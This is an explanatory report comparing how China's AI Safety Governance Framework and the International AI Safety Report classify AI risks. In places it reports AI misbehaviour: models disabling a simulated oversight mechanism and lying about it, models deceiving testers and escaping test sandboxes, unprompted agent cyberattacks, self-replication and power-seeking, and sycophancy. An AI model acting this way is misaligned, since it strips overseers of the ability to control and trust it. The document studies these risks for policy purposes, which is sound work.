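# China's AI Safety Governance Framework and the International AI Safety Report: how their risk categories compare

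## What are the two documents, and what is each list of risks for?

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a guidance document from a Chinese standards committee that lists ways AI can cause harm and sets out countermeasures. The International AI Safety Report is a review of the scientific evidence on the most capable AI systems, written by researchers from many countries under a mandate from governments. The Framework first divides risks into those that arise in the technology and those that arise in its use, and since 2025 it has included a third group for wider effects on society. The Report divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The lists share much of their content, from AI-assisted cyberattacks to the loss of human control over AI, but their categories differ because the Framework is meant to guide countermeasures and the Report to review evidence.

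### The Framework: who writes it and what force it has

National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, published version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024, 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and 3.0 on 14 September 2026, all during the country's annual cybersecurity week. Some English texts call the committee the National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) guides its work. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls the CAC the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI.

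Other bodies do much of the drafting. TC260 gathered input for 1.0 from across the AI community, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary that also translates the CAC's notice on 2.0. That notice credits the national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT/CC, with organising the AI institutions, research institutes and companies that wrote 2.0. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei among the acknowledgements. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official release notice for 3.0, lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre, along with other institutes and companies that it does not name.

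TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is laid out like a manual. It opens with principles and a list of risks, followed by technical countermeasures, governance measures, and guidelines for the people who develop, deploy, operate and use AI. Three appendices cover how to grade risks, how to manage AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out actions as well as answering questions), and principles for trustworthy AI.

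No version of China's framework is law. In *China*, an overview of 1.0 for legal practitioners, Zhang writes that the framework is neither a mandatory law or regulation nor a national standard, and the CAC's notice calls 2.0 a "technical document" of the committee. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that 3.0 is not mandatory either, but serves as a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee AI products.

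Sheehan and Singer compare the Framework to the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is also voluntary guidance that can feed into standards and rules. They expect China to turn its guidance into binding instruments much faster, and the record so far partly supports them. In January 2025, four months after 1.0, TC260 issued a draft map of the technical standards that the Framework would require. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, had taken effect by October 2025. Ten days after 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for classifying and grading AI risks. This sequence shows that the Framework is a fair guide to what the committee and regulator responsible for it will do next. Because the same two bodies are also responsible for the standards, the sequence does not prove that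 the Framework caused them. According to Geopolitechs, the CAC has held back from new binding laws since its rules on generative AI and keeps its influence through the Framework's yearly editions.

The framework's main audience is probably Chinese, though some evidence suggests a foreign one. TC260 publishes an official English translation, and its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) states that it was written to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic proposal of the Chinese government. But Sheehan and Singer point to the domestic standards that followed 1.0, and to the launch of 2.0 at a domestic event rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later. TC260 also launched 3.0 at a domestic event, the opening ceremony of cybersecurity week in Jinan. If Sheehan and Singer are right, the list of risks is better evidence of what Chinese regulators mean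 to act on than of what China wants other governments to hear.

### The Report: who writes it and what it leaves out

Governments asked for the Report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The first edition came out in January 2025. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out a year later and covers research published before December 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the Report. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were the lead writers on a team of more than 30, and over 100 experts contributed in all. Staff of the UK's AI Security Institute and of Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, ran the secretariat.

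Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development nominated members. The countries include China but not the United States. Panel members gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the content, so China's seat does not commit the Chinese government to the Report's categories. People from Chinese institutions also had other roles. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University were senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, was in the writing group.

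The International AI Safety Report covers general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform many different tasks. It uses the term broadly enough to include AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, and models that control robots. A diagnostic tool that does only one job would fall outside the report's scope. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework has no such limit, and version 1.0 includes self-driving cars and AI-assisted medical diagnosis among its examples.

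The 2026 edition narrowed the subject further, to "emerging risks" that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It left bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, which the 2025 edition had covered, to other assessments such as that of a UN scientific panel. A risk in the Framework may therefore be missing from the 2026 Report because it was outside the Report's scope, so its absence is not evidence that the writers thought the risk was small.

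The International AI Safety Report also makes no specific policy recommendations. It aims to help policymakers with what it calls the "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report assesses ways of managing risk, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and incident reporting, but leaves each government to decide which to require.

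### Four ways to sort one fraud

Lists of AI risks differ partly because their compilers sort risks by different criteria. In *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究*, Chinese researchers 贾, 张 and colleagues (2026) found that existing classifications of risks from language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, were fragmented, and proposed another that divides them into inherent and application risks. Four sorting rules account for most of the difference between the Framework's list and the Report's, and a single crime can illustrate all four.

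Suppose a fraudster copies a company director's voice from recordings of public speeches, then uses it to phone a clerk in the accounts department and order an urgent transfer, which the clerk makes.

Sorting by origin means asking where the trouble began. The voice software did what its makers built it to do, and the harm came from the fraudster's use of it, so the case is an application risk. If the makers had trained the software to refuse to copy a voice without consent, and the fraudster had got past the refusal with a cleverly worded instruction, part of the cause would be a weakness in the model. TC260 lists attacks of that kind among the inherent risks in 3.0. Sorting by origin is useful to a standards body because it suggests whether the model's developer or the people who offer and use the model should fix the problem.

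Sorting by intent means asking whether anybody meant to cause the harm. The fraudster did, so the International AI Safety Report places scams and fraud under malicious use. If the clerk's AI assistant had instead misread a genuine invoice and paid the wrong account, the company would have lost the same money, but the loss would belong under malfunctions. The distinction may not matter to the company, but it would matter to the police and to anyone choosing between catching criminals and building more reliable software.

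A third rule is to sort risks by the domain where the harm occurs. In 1.0, TC260 divides application risks into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. It puts realistic audio that defeats voice recognition under cyberspace risks and the use of AI in crime under real-world risks. A fraud that used a cloned voice to pass a bank's identity check would fall under both headings. Placing it under real-world risks takes some judgement, because the entry on crime mentions terrorism, violence, gambling and drugs but not fraud.

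Both documents also consider how widely AI is used. A fraudulent call that costs one firm some money is a small event, but a hundred thousand automated calls in a week are a problem for the whole banking system. TC260 introduced a five-level grading of risks in 2.0, from low to extremely serious. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a note from a European standards office in China, the grade depends on the setting in which people use the AI, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. The Report covers scale in its third category, systemic risks, which Bengio and colleagues define as those that result from widespread deployment across society and the economy. If cloned voices became so common that nobody trusted a telephone call, that loss of trust would arguably be a systemic risk, though each separate fraud would still be malicious use.

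Both documents use more than one rule to sort risks. TC260 sorts them by origin, then divides application risks largely by domain, and grades severity separately. The International AI Safety Report separates malicious use from malfunctions by intent, and distinguishes systemic risks by breadth of deployment. One event can therefore fit two categories, and two careful readers may classify it differently.

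The fraud example also shows what each list is for. In 1.0, TC260 follows its list with measures, and those relevant to fraud include clear labels on AI output and the removal of features that people might abuse. Bengio and colleagues report that cases of AI-assisted scams and fraud are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and how severe they are remain limited. Someone writing a standard needs the measures, while a minister deciding whether the problem is large enough to justify a new law needs the evidence.

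### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全), translated as "safety" in the Framework's English title, can mean either "safety" or "security". English speakers usually distinguish the two, at least in technical writing, using "safety" for accidents and unintended harm and "security" for matters involving attackers or the interests of a state. A Chinese author can use *anquan* for all of these, which leaves the translator to choose the English word.

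Translators render the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) as either "safety" or "security". The official English version of TC260's title has "safety governance" for *anquan zhili* (安全治理), while the English title of the paper by 贾 and colleagues has "security governance". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, used both words in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, a partial translation of a report from a Chinese state research academy. The official English of 1.0 also uses both. One heading reads "Safety and security risks", the next chapter is a "Classification of AI safety risks", and entries in that chapter concern "supply chain security" and "computing infrastructure security". The Chinese text of 3.0 uses *anquan* throughout, including in the terms for national security and cybersecurity and in the committee's name.

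Some entries that look out of place in English make more sense under the heading of *anquan*, which includes the security of a nation's supplies. For example, TC260 lists export controls by other countries that cut off supplies of chips and software among the inherent risks of AI. An English reader would expect a document on "AI safety" to cover faulty or dangerous systems rather than trade policy.

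The Chinese word 安全, which means both safety and security, only partly explains why the Framework groups accidents with attacks. Version 3.0 uses separate words for misuse, abuse and malicious use (误用, 滥用 and 恶用), so it could have sorted risks by intent. The Report's division between malfunctions and malicious use is close to the English distinction between safety and security, but English usage is loose too. The governments at Bletchley counted cybersecurity among the "safety risks" of frontier AI, and the UK's AI Security Institute helps to run the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report.

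For these reasons, this report compares entries by what they describe, regardless of their labels. It lists each document's categories, edition by edition, and then shows whether each entry in one list has a full match in the other, a partial match, a match split over several categories, or no match. The last part covers the entries that fit badly, such as AI agents that break into real computer systems, and what the difference changes for the people who regulate and build AI.

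## How does the Chinese framework sort AI risks, and how has that changed?

TC260's first version, in 2024, sorted AI risks into inherent risks, which come from the technology, and application risks, which come from its use. Version 2.0 added a third group, derivative risks, for wider effects on society, the environment and ethics, and moved the entries that 1.0 had called ethical into it. Version 3.0 keeps all three groups but rearranges their contents, largely to make room for AI agents and robots.

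### Version 1.0: two groups and seven headings

Version 1.0 of TC260's framework identifies risks from two perspectives, the technology itself and its application. Its risk chapter has 26 entries under seven headings, with 13 entries for each perspective.

| Group | Heading | Entries | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Models and algorithms | 6 | Outputs that nobody can explain or trace; bias; poor performance in changing conditions; theft of a model or tampering with it; invented facts; inputs crafted to mislead a model |
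| Inherent | Data | 4 | Unlawful collection and use; false, harmful or sabotaged training data; careless labelling; leaks |
| Inherent | AI systems | 3 | Flaws and backdoors in development tools; attacks on computing infrastructure; foreign restrictions on supplies |
| Application | Cyberspace | 5 | Harmful content; unlabelled AI output and defeated identity checks; staff who type secrets into AI services; cyberattacks; flaws that pass from one model to others built on it |
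| Application | Real-world | 3 | Failures in services such as transport and medicine; crime; weapons and other dual-use technology |
| Application | Cognitive | 2 | Personalised information that narrows what people see; propaganda and interference in other countries |
| Application | Ethical | 3 | Discrimination and a wider "intelligence divide"; upheaval in work, family and education; AI that escapes human control |

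TC260 lists some harms more than once among the 26 entries, at different stages between design and use. Discrimination appears at least four times: as a bias that designers build into an algorithm, as an error amplified by poor labelling of training data, as a feature of AI-generated content, and as unequal treatment of people whom AI has sorted into groups. Cyberattacks appear under cyberspace risks, as phishing and password cracking, and again under real-world risks, where "cyber weapons" are listed with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The number of entries under a heading therefore reflects how finely the committee divided a subject, and is a poor guide to how much the committee worries about it.

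The ethical heading is the least uniform of the seven. It includes biased recruitment tools and machines that seize power, which have little in common as technical problems. The committee probably grouped them because both could change society as a whole, and the other three application headings had no obvious place for such changes.

The heading a risk is listed under matters because the chapter on technical measures in 1.0 uses the same seven headings, in the same order. Under data, TC260 asks developers to keep sensitive material about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training data. Under real-world risks, it asks for better tracing of who ends up using an AI system and for what, to prevent its use in making such weapons. The first measure under ethical risks is to filter training data and check outputs, which is a sensible remedy for discrimination but offers little protection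 against an AI that copies itself to escape control.

### Version 2.0: a third group takes in the ethical entries

SESEC describes the derivative group in version 2.0 as the large-scale social and environmental effects of AI: lost jobs, pressure on resources and energy, and ethical concerns such as amplified bias and threats to education and innovation. Version 1.0 has only two groups, so Geopolitechs is mistaken in saying that it includes a derivative group too. Two of the examples Geopolitechs gives, data centres' electricity use and students who lose creativity by relying on AI, match new material in 2.0.

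At least two of the three ethical entries moved into the derivative group almost word for word. Jiang (2025) quotes both at length in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, for China Daily. The entry on social order still covers changes in the tools and relations of production that upset traditional views of employment, childbirth and education. The entry on escape from human control still describes AI acquiring outside resources, replicating itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, but TC260 added a new opening about a possible sudden "leap" in intelligence beyond expectations. The third entry, on discrimination, corresponds to the amplified bias that SESEC places in the derivative group.

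The third group filled a gap in the scheme. In 1.0, TC260 traced all risks to technical flaws or to misuse, abuse and malicious use, but the spread of AI can cause many social harms even when every product works and every user behaves well. Software that replaces a clerk does what its maker and buyer intended, and a data centre that takes too much water from a dry district may be running perfectly.

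Several of the derivative risks are new. TC260 warns that capital, technology and data are becoming more important in the economy while the value of labour falls, with "a marked decline in demand for traditional labor". It also warns that disorderly construction of computing facilities is using up electricity, land and water. According to Jiang, the committee also warns of addictive products that imitate human company and make users emotionally dependent. Sheehan and Singer note two others, the loss of independent learning and creative ability, and ethical problems in sciences such as genetics, where AI makes biological information easier to obtain.

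Sheehan and Singer call the passage on labour in version 2.0 a marked upgrade on 1.0, where they found the reference to work brief and ambiguous. That is fair, but TC260 also kept the older sentence, so version 2.0 covers employment twice, as an economic loss and, in the sentence from 1.0, as a change in customs.

TC260 also rewrote its warning about weapons. In 1.0 the committee warned that AI would reduce the skill that non-experts need to design or acquire nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. In 2.0 it explains how this could happen. Developers train models on text so broad that it may include the basic science of such weapons, and some systems can also look up outside documents while composing an answer. TC260 calls this a "loss of control" over weapons knowledge and capabilities, which extremists or terrorists may then obtain. In the derivative entry on self-awareness,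 the same phrase refers to people losing control of the AI itself.

Version 2.0 also pays more attention to open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Sheehan and Singer regard it as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of these models. Defects in a widely copied model can spread to everything that others build on it, and criminals can more easily train malicious versions. Version 1.0 already had an entry on flaws that pass from a foundation model to models built on it, but did not mention open-source models. Sheehan and Singer find the proposed remedy unsatisfying because it amounts to better assessment of how flaws spread.

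TC260 also changed how it organised the framework's guidelines. Version 1.0 gave separate guidelines to developers, service providers, users in important sectors and the general public. Version 2.0 organised them by four stages: research and development, deployment, operation, and use. Geopolitechs counted more than 30 measures across these stages, and compared 1.0 to a declaration and 2.0 to an instruction manual. Version 3.0 keeps the four stages.

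The list grew only a little. Version 1.0 had 26 risks, and Sheehan and Singer count nearly 30 in version 2.0. Some of the derivative risks were already in the Framework, so the larger change was in how the committee explained and grouped risks.

### Grading: how serious a risk is

The three groups show where a risk comes from, while grading is meant to show how much protection it calls for. SESEC notes that 1.0 contained only the idea of grading AI systems, but in 2.0 TC260 graded the risks. This matters because one system can serve many purposes, and a grade for a risk can change with the system's use while a grade for the system would not.

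A hypothetical hospital shows how the three factors, application scenario, level of intelligence and scale, could change the grade. If staff use a language model to summarise patients' comments about the canteen, a mistake does little damage. If doctors use the same model to summarise drug records, the scenario is more dangerous. If the hospital connects the model to its ordering system and lets it choose the drugs, the level of intelligence also adds to the risk, because the system now makes decisions that doctors used to make. If every hospital in the province adopts the system, the scale increases too, and one flaw can affect patients in all of them.

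The five risk levels, from lowest to highest, are low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. TC260 asks each sector's regulators to adapt the scheme to their own field, so a health regulator and a financial regulator could draw the lines differently. Sheehan and Singer describe the scheme as relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic. More exact rules would have to come from the formal standard that TC260 began to prepare soon after version 2.0. SESEC gives its title as *Cybersecurity Technology – Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application*.

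In version 3.0, TC260 includes the same three factors in its agile governance principle and adds that countermeasures should match the risk's grade. AI law scholar Wen Yuheng supports this approach in a China Central Television interview excerpted in China Daily. Wen argues that safety and innovation have no fixed balance point, and that how strict safety measures are should depend on the specific risks people find as they innovate.

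The scheme could grade a powerful model too low while it is still in its developer's laboratory, unless a regulator treats testing as a dangerous scenario in its own right. Two of the three factors, application scenario and scale, describe AI in use, so the model's grade would depend almost entirely on the third, its level of intelligence. Yet TC260 itself describes cases in version 3.0 in which models under test broke out of their isolated environments and entered real systems.

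### Version 3.0: the same groups, rebuilt

In the preface to 3.0, TC260 says that within a year models became better at planning long tasks, remembering long contexts and reasoning through complex problems. It adds that products such as work assistants and phones with built-in agents brought these abilities to the general public, and that AI was moving from "answering questions" to "carrying out tasks". The committee expects cyberattacks to become more automated, larger and more capable, and dangers in cyberspace to spread into the physical world.

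The preface then discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to improve AI and the improved version does the same again. TC260 states that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own development in this way, and that whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control calls for attention and vigilance. The preface gives no measurement or example to support the claim, and it does not predict that people will lose control. But the subject is more prominent than in 1.0, which treated uncontrollable AI as a future possibility and put it last in the risk chapter.

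The principles changed in the same direction. Version 1.0 had four, and TC260 added a fifth in 2.0, on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control. In 3.0, that principle describes agents whose behaviour escapes control as a prominent risk, and calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always remains under human control. Another principle in 1.0 promised timely action against threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights. Version 3.0 adds threats to human survival and development, and TC260 wants to study shared rules for catastrophic risks. Still, both 1.0 and 3.0 make the innovative development of AI a priority, and 3.0 calls it the first priority.

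In version 3.0, TC260 also explains its three groups more fully by describing AI in three ways. As information technology, AI has technical defects and weak points, which are the inherent risks. As a tool for raising productivity, it is open to misuse, abuse and malicious use, which produce the application risks. As a science that imitates and extends human intelligence, it affects social structures, the natural environment, culture and ethical norms, and might escape human control, which are the derivative risks.

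The inherent group grew from 13 entries in 1.0 to 17 in 3.0:

| Heading in 1.0 | Entries | Heading in 3.0 | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and algorithms | 6 | Models | 4 |
| | | Algorithms | 3 |
| Data | 4 | Data | 7 |
| AI systems | 3 | Computing facilities and operating environment | 3 |

Five of the 17 had no entry of their own in 1.0: unreliable safety mechanisms, models that behave in ways their developers did not expect, training data of unclear origin, false statements about individuals, and defects in synthetic data, which computers generate for training. TC260 dropped the separate entry on theft and tampering and now covers its parts under attacks on models and weaknesses in computing facilities. The other twelve subjects carry over from 1.0, some of them split or merged. For instance, the entry on improper and poisoned training data became two, while those on unlawful collection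 and leaks became one.

The application chapter changed more. It opens with four entries on AI agents and four on embodied AI, which is AI that acts through a physical body, such as a warehouse robot or a vehicle. The next heading covers AI's impact on cybersecurity, and its first three entries are the spread of attack capabilities, defences that lag behind, and attacks that AI systems launch on their own.

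In version 1.0, the application headings named the area where harm occurred. The first two headings in version 3.0 instead name types of system, agents and embodied AI, and their entries follow how each system works. The agent entries cover identity and permissions, reasoning and planning, tool use, and memory. The embodied AI entries range from sensing the surroundings to physical action, contact with people, and cooperation among many machines. A company that builds agents or robots can therefore find the entries on its product in one place.

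The drawback is that the line between inherent and application risks is less clear. An agent may misunderstand its instructions because its reasoning is limited, or store a false memory and act on it later. TC260 lists these as application risks, although they are technical weaknesses that can cause harm without anyone misusing the agent. Emotional dependence is also hard to classify. Version 2.0 listed dependence on products that imitate human company as a derivative risk, while version 3.0 lists dependence on companion robots as an application risk, under embodied AI.

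Loss of control also falls into more than one group. The introduction to the risk chapter lists escape from human control as a derivative risk, but models that deceive their testers are an inherent risk and agents that start cyberattacks unprompted are an application risk. TC260 illustrates the last two with boxed descriptions of reported behaviour. In the Chinese text, its appendix on managing the risks of agents runs to about nine pages, almost as long as the whole risk chapter.

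One apparent change to the derivative group comes only from translation. The English contents page of 3.0 uses "secondary safety risks" for the chapter on risks and "derivative safety risks" for the chapter on countermeasures, but the Chinese term, 衍生, is the same in both.

### Why the committee keeps revising the list

Most commentators attribute the revisions to the speed of technological change. According to Jiang, the preface to 2.0 describes recent breakthroughs as "beyond expectation" and points to reasoning models and to small, efficient open-source models that made AI much easier to deploy. For 3.0, the explanation is agents. In the Chinese text of Wen's interview, in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen dates the change to the end of 2025, when large models moved on from answering questions to carrying out tasks. Wen says agents and embodied AI have their own headings because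 what agents do in cyberspace now affects the physical world, whereas in the internet age people carried behaviour and information from the physical world into cyberspace.

This account fits the new headings well, but it oversimplifies the timing. Agents did not appear suddenly between the two editions. In September 2025, Geopolitechs was already citing the evolution of large models into agents as a reason for version 2.0. It seems more likely that the committee had known about agents for some time and reorganised the list once they were in wide use and had begun to cause incidents.

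Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, argued that the core aim in 2.0 had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, and called this a "major leap". Wang also saw the derivative group as going beyond familiar topics such as harmful content and "cognitive confrontation" to include social structures, science and humanity's long-term survival. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, also stressed the new principle on control. Hong gave a diplomatic reason for the update as well, saying that it brought China closer to international practice, for example on labelling AI-generated content so that people can trace its source.

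Wang Yingchun's commentary appeared on the website of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which guides the Framework, so it is good evidence of how the regulator wanted people to understand version 2.0, but weaker evidence of what officials will enforce. Sheehan and Singer point out that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and do not expect that to change. They read the new attention to weapons and loss of control as an attempt to prepare for dangers that may emerge on a large scale.

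Officials from the bodies that drafted 3.0 talk more about practical gaps. In CCTV's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the regulator's data and technology support centre says that China still lacks regular professional testing for polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies wants tests to change in content and scope as the technology does, and to combine companies' own assessments, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. The committee revises its list every year, which suits both concerns.

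TC260 had already written in 1.0 that risks exist at every stage from design to maintenance, and 1.0 had entries on data, algorithms, models, applications and supply chains. CCTV's report also describes 3.0 as widening the view from single technical steps to the whole process across these five subjects, which overstates the change. Xinhua's release notice is closer to the texts. It says the core logic of classifying risks, responding with technology and governing comprehensively is unchanged, while the classification and the measures have been updated.

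### Where the four headings of 2024 stand now

The cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical headings of 1.0 changed in different ways. The ethical entries are the easiest to follow because they moved as a group. For the other three headings, the table lists the main subjects that continue in 2.0 and the opening headings of the application chapter in 3.0. Those opening headings start on page 6 of the Chinese text and the chapter runs to page 12, so a subject missing from the last column may still appear later in the chapter.

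| Heading in 1.0 | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace | Application risks, 5 entries | Harmful information and deepfakes remain major subjects | Cyberattacks come under the impact on cybersecurity, which begins with 3 entries |
| Real-world | Application risks, 3 entries | The weapons entry has a fuller explanation of how people could obtain the knowledge | Accidents with robots and vehicles come under embodied AI, which has 4 entries |
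| Cognitive | Application risks, 2 entries | "Cognitive confrontation" remains a subject, outside the derivative group | No direct counterpart among the opening headings |
| Ethical | Application risks, 3 entries | Derivative risks | Derivative risks, including effects on ethical norms and escape from human control |

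## How does the International AI Safety Report sort AI risks, and how has that changed?

Both full editions of the International AI Safety Report sort risks into three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The number of sub-categories fell from 13 in the January 2025 edition to eight in the February 2026 edition because the Report's scope narrowed.

### The three categories

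In the glossary of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues define malicious use as intentionally using something, such as an AI system, to cause harm. A malfunction is a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended, resulting in wrong or harmful outputs or disruption. Systemic risks result from widespread AI deployment, and the harm comes from how AI changes human behaviour, organisations and social structures, "rather than directly from AI capabilities".

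The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in nearly the opposite sense, to mean a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might therefore pose a systemic risk under EU law, but the Report would list that danger under malicious use.

A translation program can illustrate all three categories. If a criminal uses it to write fake invoices in twelve languages, that is malicious use. If it drops the word "not" from a medical leaflet and a patient takes the wrong dose, that is a malfunction. If it works well and agencies everywhere stop hiring junior translators, the loss of work is a systemic risk, because it results from neither malicious use nor a malfunction.

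Bengio and colleagues say the categories are a way to analyse different mechanisms of harm and are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. They add that including a risk does not imply that it is likely or severe. The Report has no counterpart to the five risk levels in TC260's Framework.

The scheme predates the first full edition. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), published that May, already had a category for malicious use and separated risks from "cross-cutting risk factors", meaning conditions that contribute to several risks at once. The 2025 edition similarly puts open-weight models, whose central components anyone can download, in their own section at the end of the risk chapter, outside the three categories. The 2026 edition moves that section to the chapter on managing risk.

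### The two lists side by side

| Category | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content | AI-generated content and criminal activity |
| | Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation |
| | Cyber offence | Cyberattacks |
| | Biological and chemical attacks | Biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability issues | Reliability challenges |
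| | Bias | None |
| | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market risks | Labour market impacts |
| | Global AI research and development divide | None |
| | Market concentration and single points of failure | None |
| | Risks to the environment | None |
| | Risks to privacy | None |
| | Risks of copyright infringement | None |
| | None | Risks to human autonomy |

Most of the new names are only rewordings, but the entry on manipulation became broader. In 2025 it dealt mainly with campaigns that use fake content to sway public opinion, for instance before an election. The 2026 entry covers AI content that changes people's beliefs or behaviour more generally, including "sycophancy", a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy.

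Human autonomy is the only new entry, but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) had already discussed parts of it, with excessive reliance on AI under reliability and emotional dependence under manipulation.

The six entries that disappeared were one malfunction, bias, and five systemic risks. Bengio described bias as systematic errors that favour certain groups or worldviews, and cited new evidence that a model's answers can vary with the user's dialect. The research divide was the concentration of AI development in a few Western countries and China, largely because poorer countries lack computing power. Market concentration was a risk because a single bug could cause hospitals or banks that relied on the same few systems to fail at once. The environmental entry covered energy, water and raw materials, and the privacy entry covered leaks of personal data and the use of AI to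 infer sensitive facts about people. The copyright entry was also linked to safety, because companies facing legal uncertainty over their training data were disclosing less about it, which made outside safety research harder.

### What the eight current entries cover, and on what evidence

Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence robust for some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media. For risks that depend on future capabilities, they rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

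The entry on criminal activity covers fraud, blackmail, defamation and sexual images made without consent, including images of children. It cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent, and an experiment in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. It also draws on incident databases, but these count only reported cases, and many victims stay silent out of embarrassment.

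The best evidence on influence and manipulation comes from experiments. In one study with 1,242 participants, talking to an AI system shifted people's beliefs about trivia answers by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 for talking to another person. Evidence from outside the laboratory is much weaker. Only about 1% of social media content flagged as misleading was classified as AI-generated, and distributing a message often costs more than writing it.

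The section on cyberattacks covers attacks from the choice of a target to the theft or destruction of data. It draws on competitions, benchmarks and AI companies' own reports of misuse. In one competition, an AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers planted in real software. In November 2025, a developer reported that an attacker had automated 80–90% of an intrusion. Bengio and colleagues could not say whether AI had made attacks more frequent, because better detection would also raise the number recorded.

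Biological and chemical risks arise when AI helps people make weapons, for example by explaining laboratory procedures or designing toxins. Researchers test models' knowledge and measure "uplift", which is how much better people perform a task with AI than with, for example, internet access alone. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at solving problems with virology procedures. Earlier uplift studies found little or no effect, but a more recent one found a substantial effect. Laws and treaties restrict tests of real weapons work, so researchers often substitute harmless tasks such as growing low-risk bacteria, and nobody knows exactly how well the results apply to weapons work.

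Much of the evidence on cyberattacks and weapons comes from AI companies, whose publications Bengio and colleagues mark with an asterisk. The companies can see misuse that outsiders cannot, but they choose what to publish.

Reliability challenges include invented facts, faulty code, misleading medical advice and mistakes by AI agents. The report describes many actual failures, such as legal briefs that cited court decisions that do not exist. In one study, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. The report contains little evidence from real use about failures among several agents working together.

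Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues say this would require an AI with the capabilities to undermine control, a tendency to use them that way, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. Their evidence consists of theory and laboratory experiments. In one experiment, models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Experts disagree widely about the risk. Some find even human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

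The labour market entry is based on economic data. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect of AI on overall employment, but several others found that employment had fallen among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Four months after the release of ChatGPT, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Forecasts vary mainly because economists disagree about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people.

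Human autonomy is the ability to form one's own beliefs and goals and act on them. The report's entry on autonomy covers the loss of skills, excessive trust in automated advice and emotional dependence on AI companions, which are chatbots built to imitate personal relationships. Most of the studies are recent and short. In one, clinicians who had worked with AI for some months became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. Another, with 666 participants, linked heavier use of AI to weaker critical thinking, but it relied on self-assessments and could not show which caused the other. Some studies of companions found more loneliness among heavy users, while others found less.

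### Why the 2026 edition covers less

Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the report's scope after extensive consultation. They reason that governments face the hardest choices where scientific understanding is weakest, so a careful review of the evidence is most useful there. To set the scope, they refer to the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which describes misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity as risks that arise particularly at the frontier of AI, and separately recognises effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy.

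The 2025 edition lists harms that were already well established, including scams, sexual imagery, biased outputs, unreliable answers and privacy violations. The 2026 edition drops bias and privacy but keeps the other three, so thin evidence cannot fully explain what was cut. The Bletchley declaration offers a better explanation, since it recognises fairness and privacy separately, among AI's broader effects. It does not explain why the labour market entry remains, which is probably because forecasts in that area depend so heavily on how capable AI becomes.

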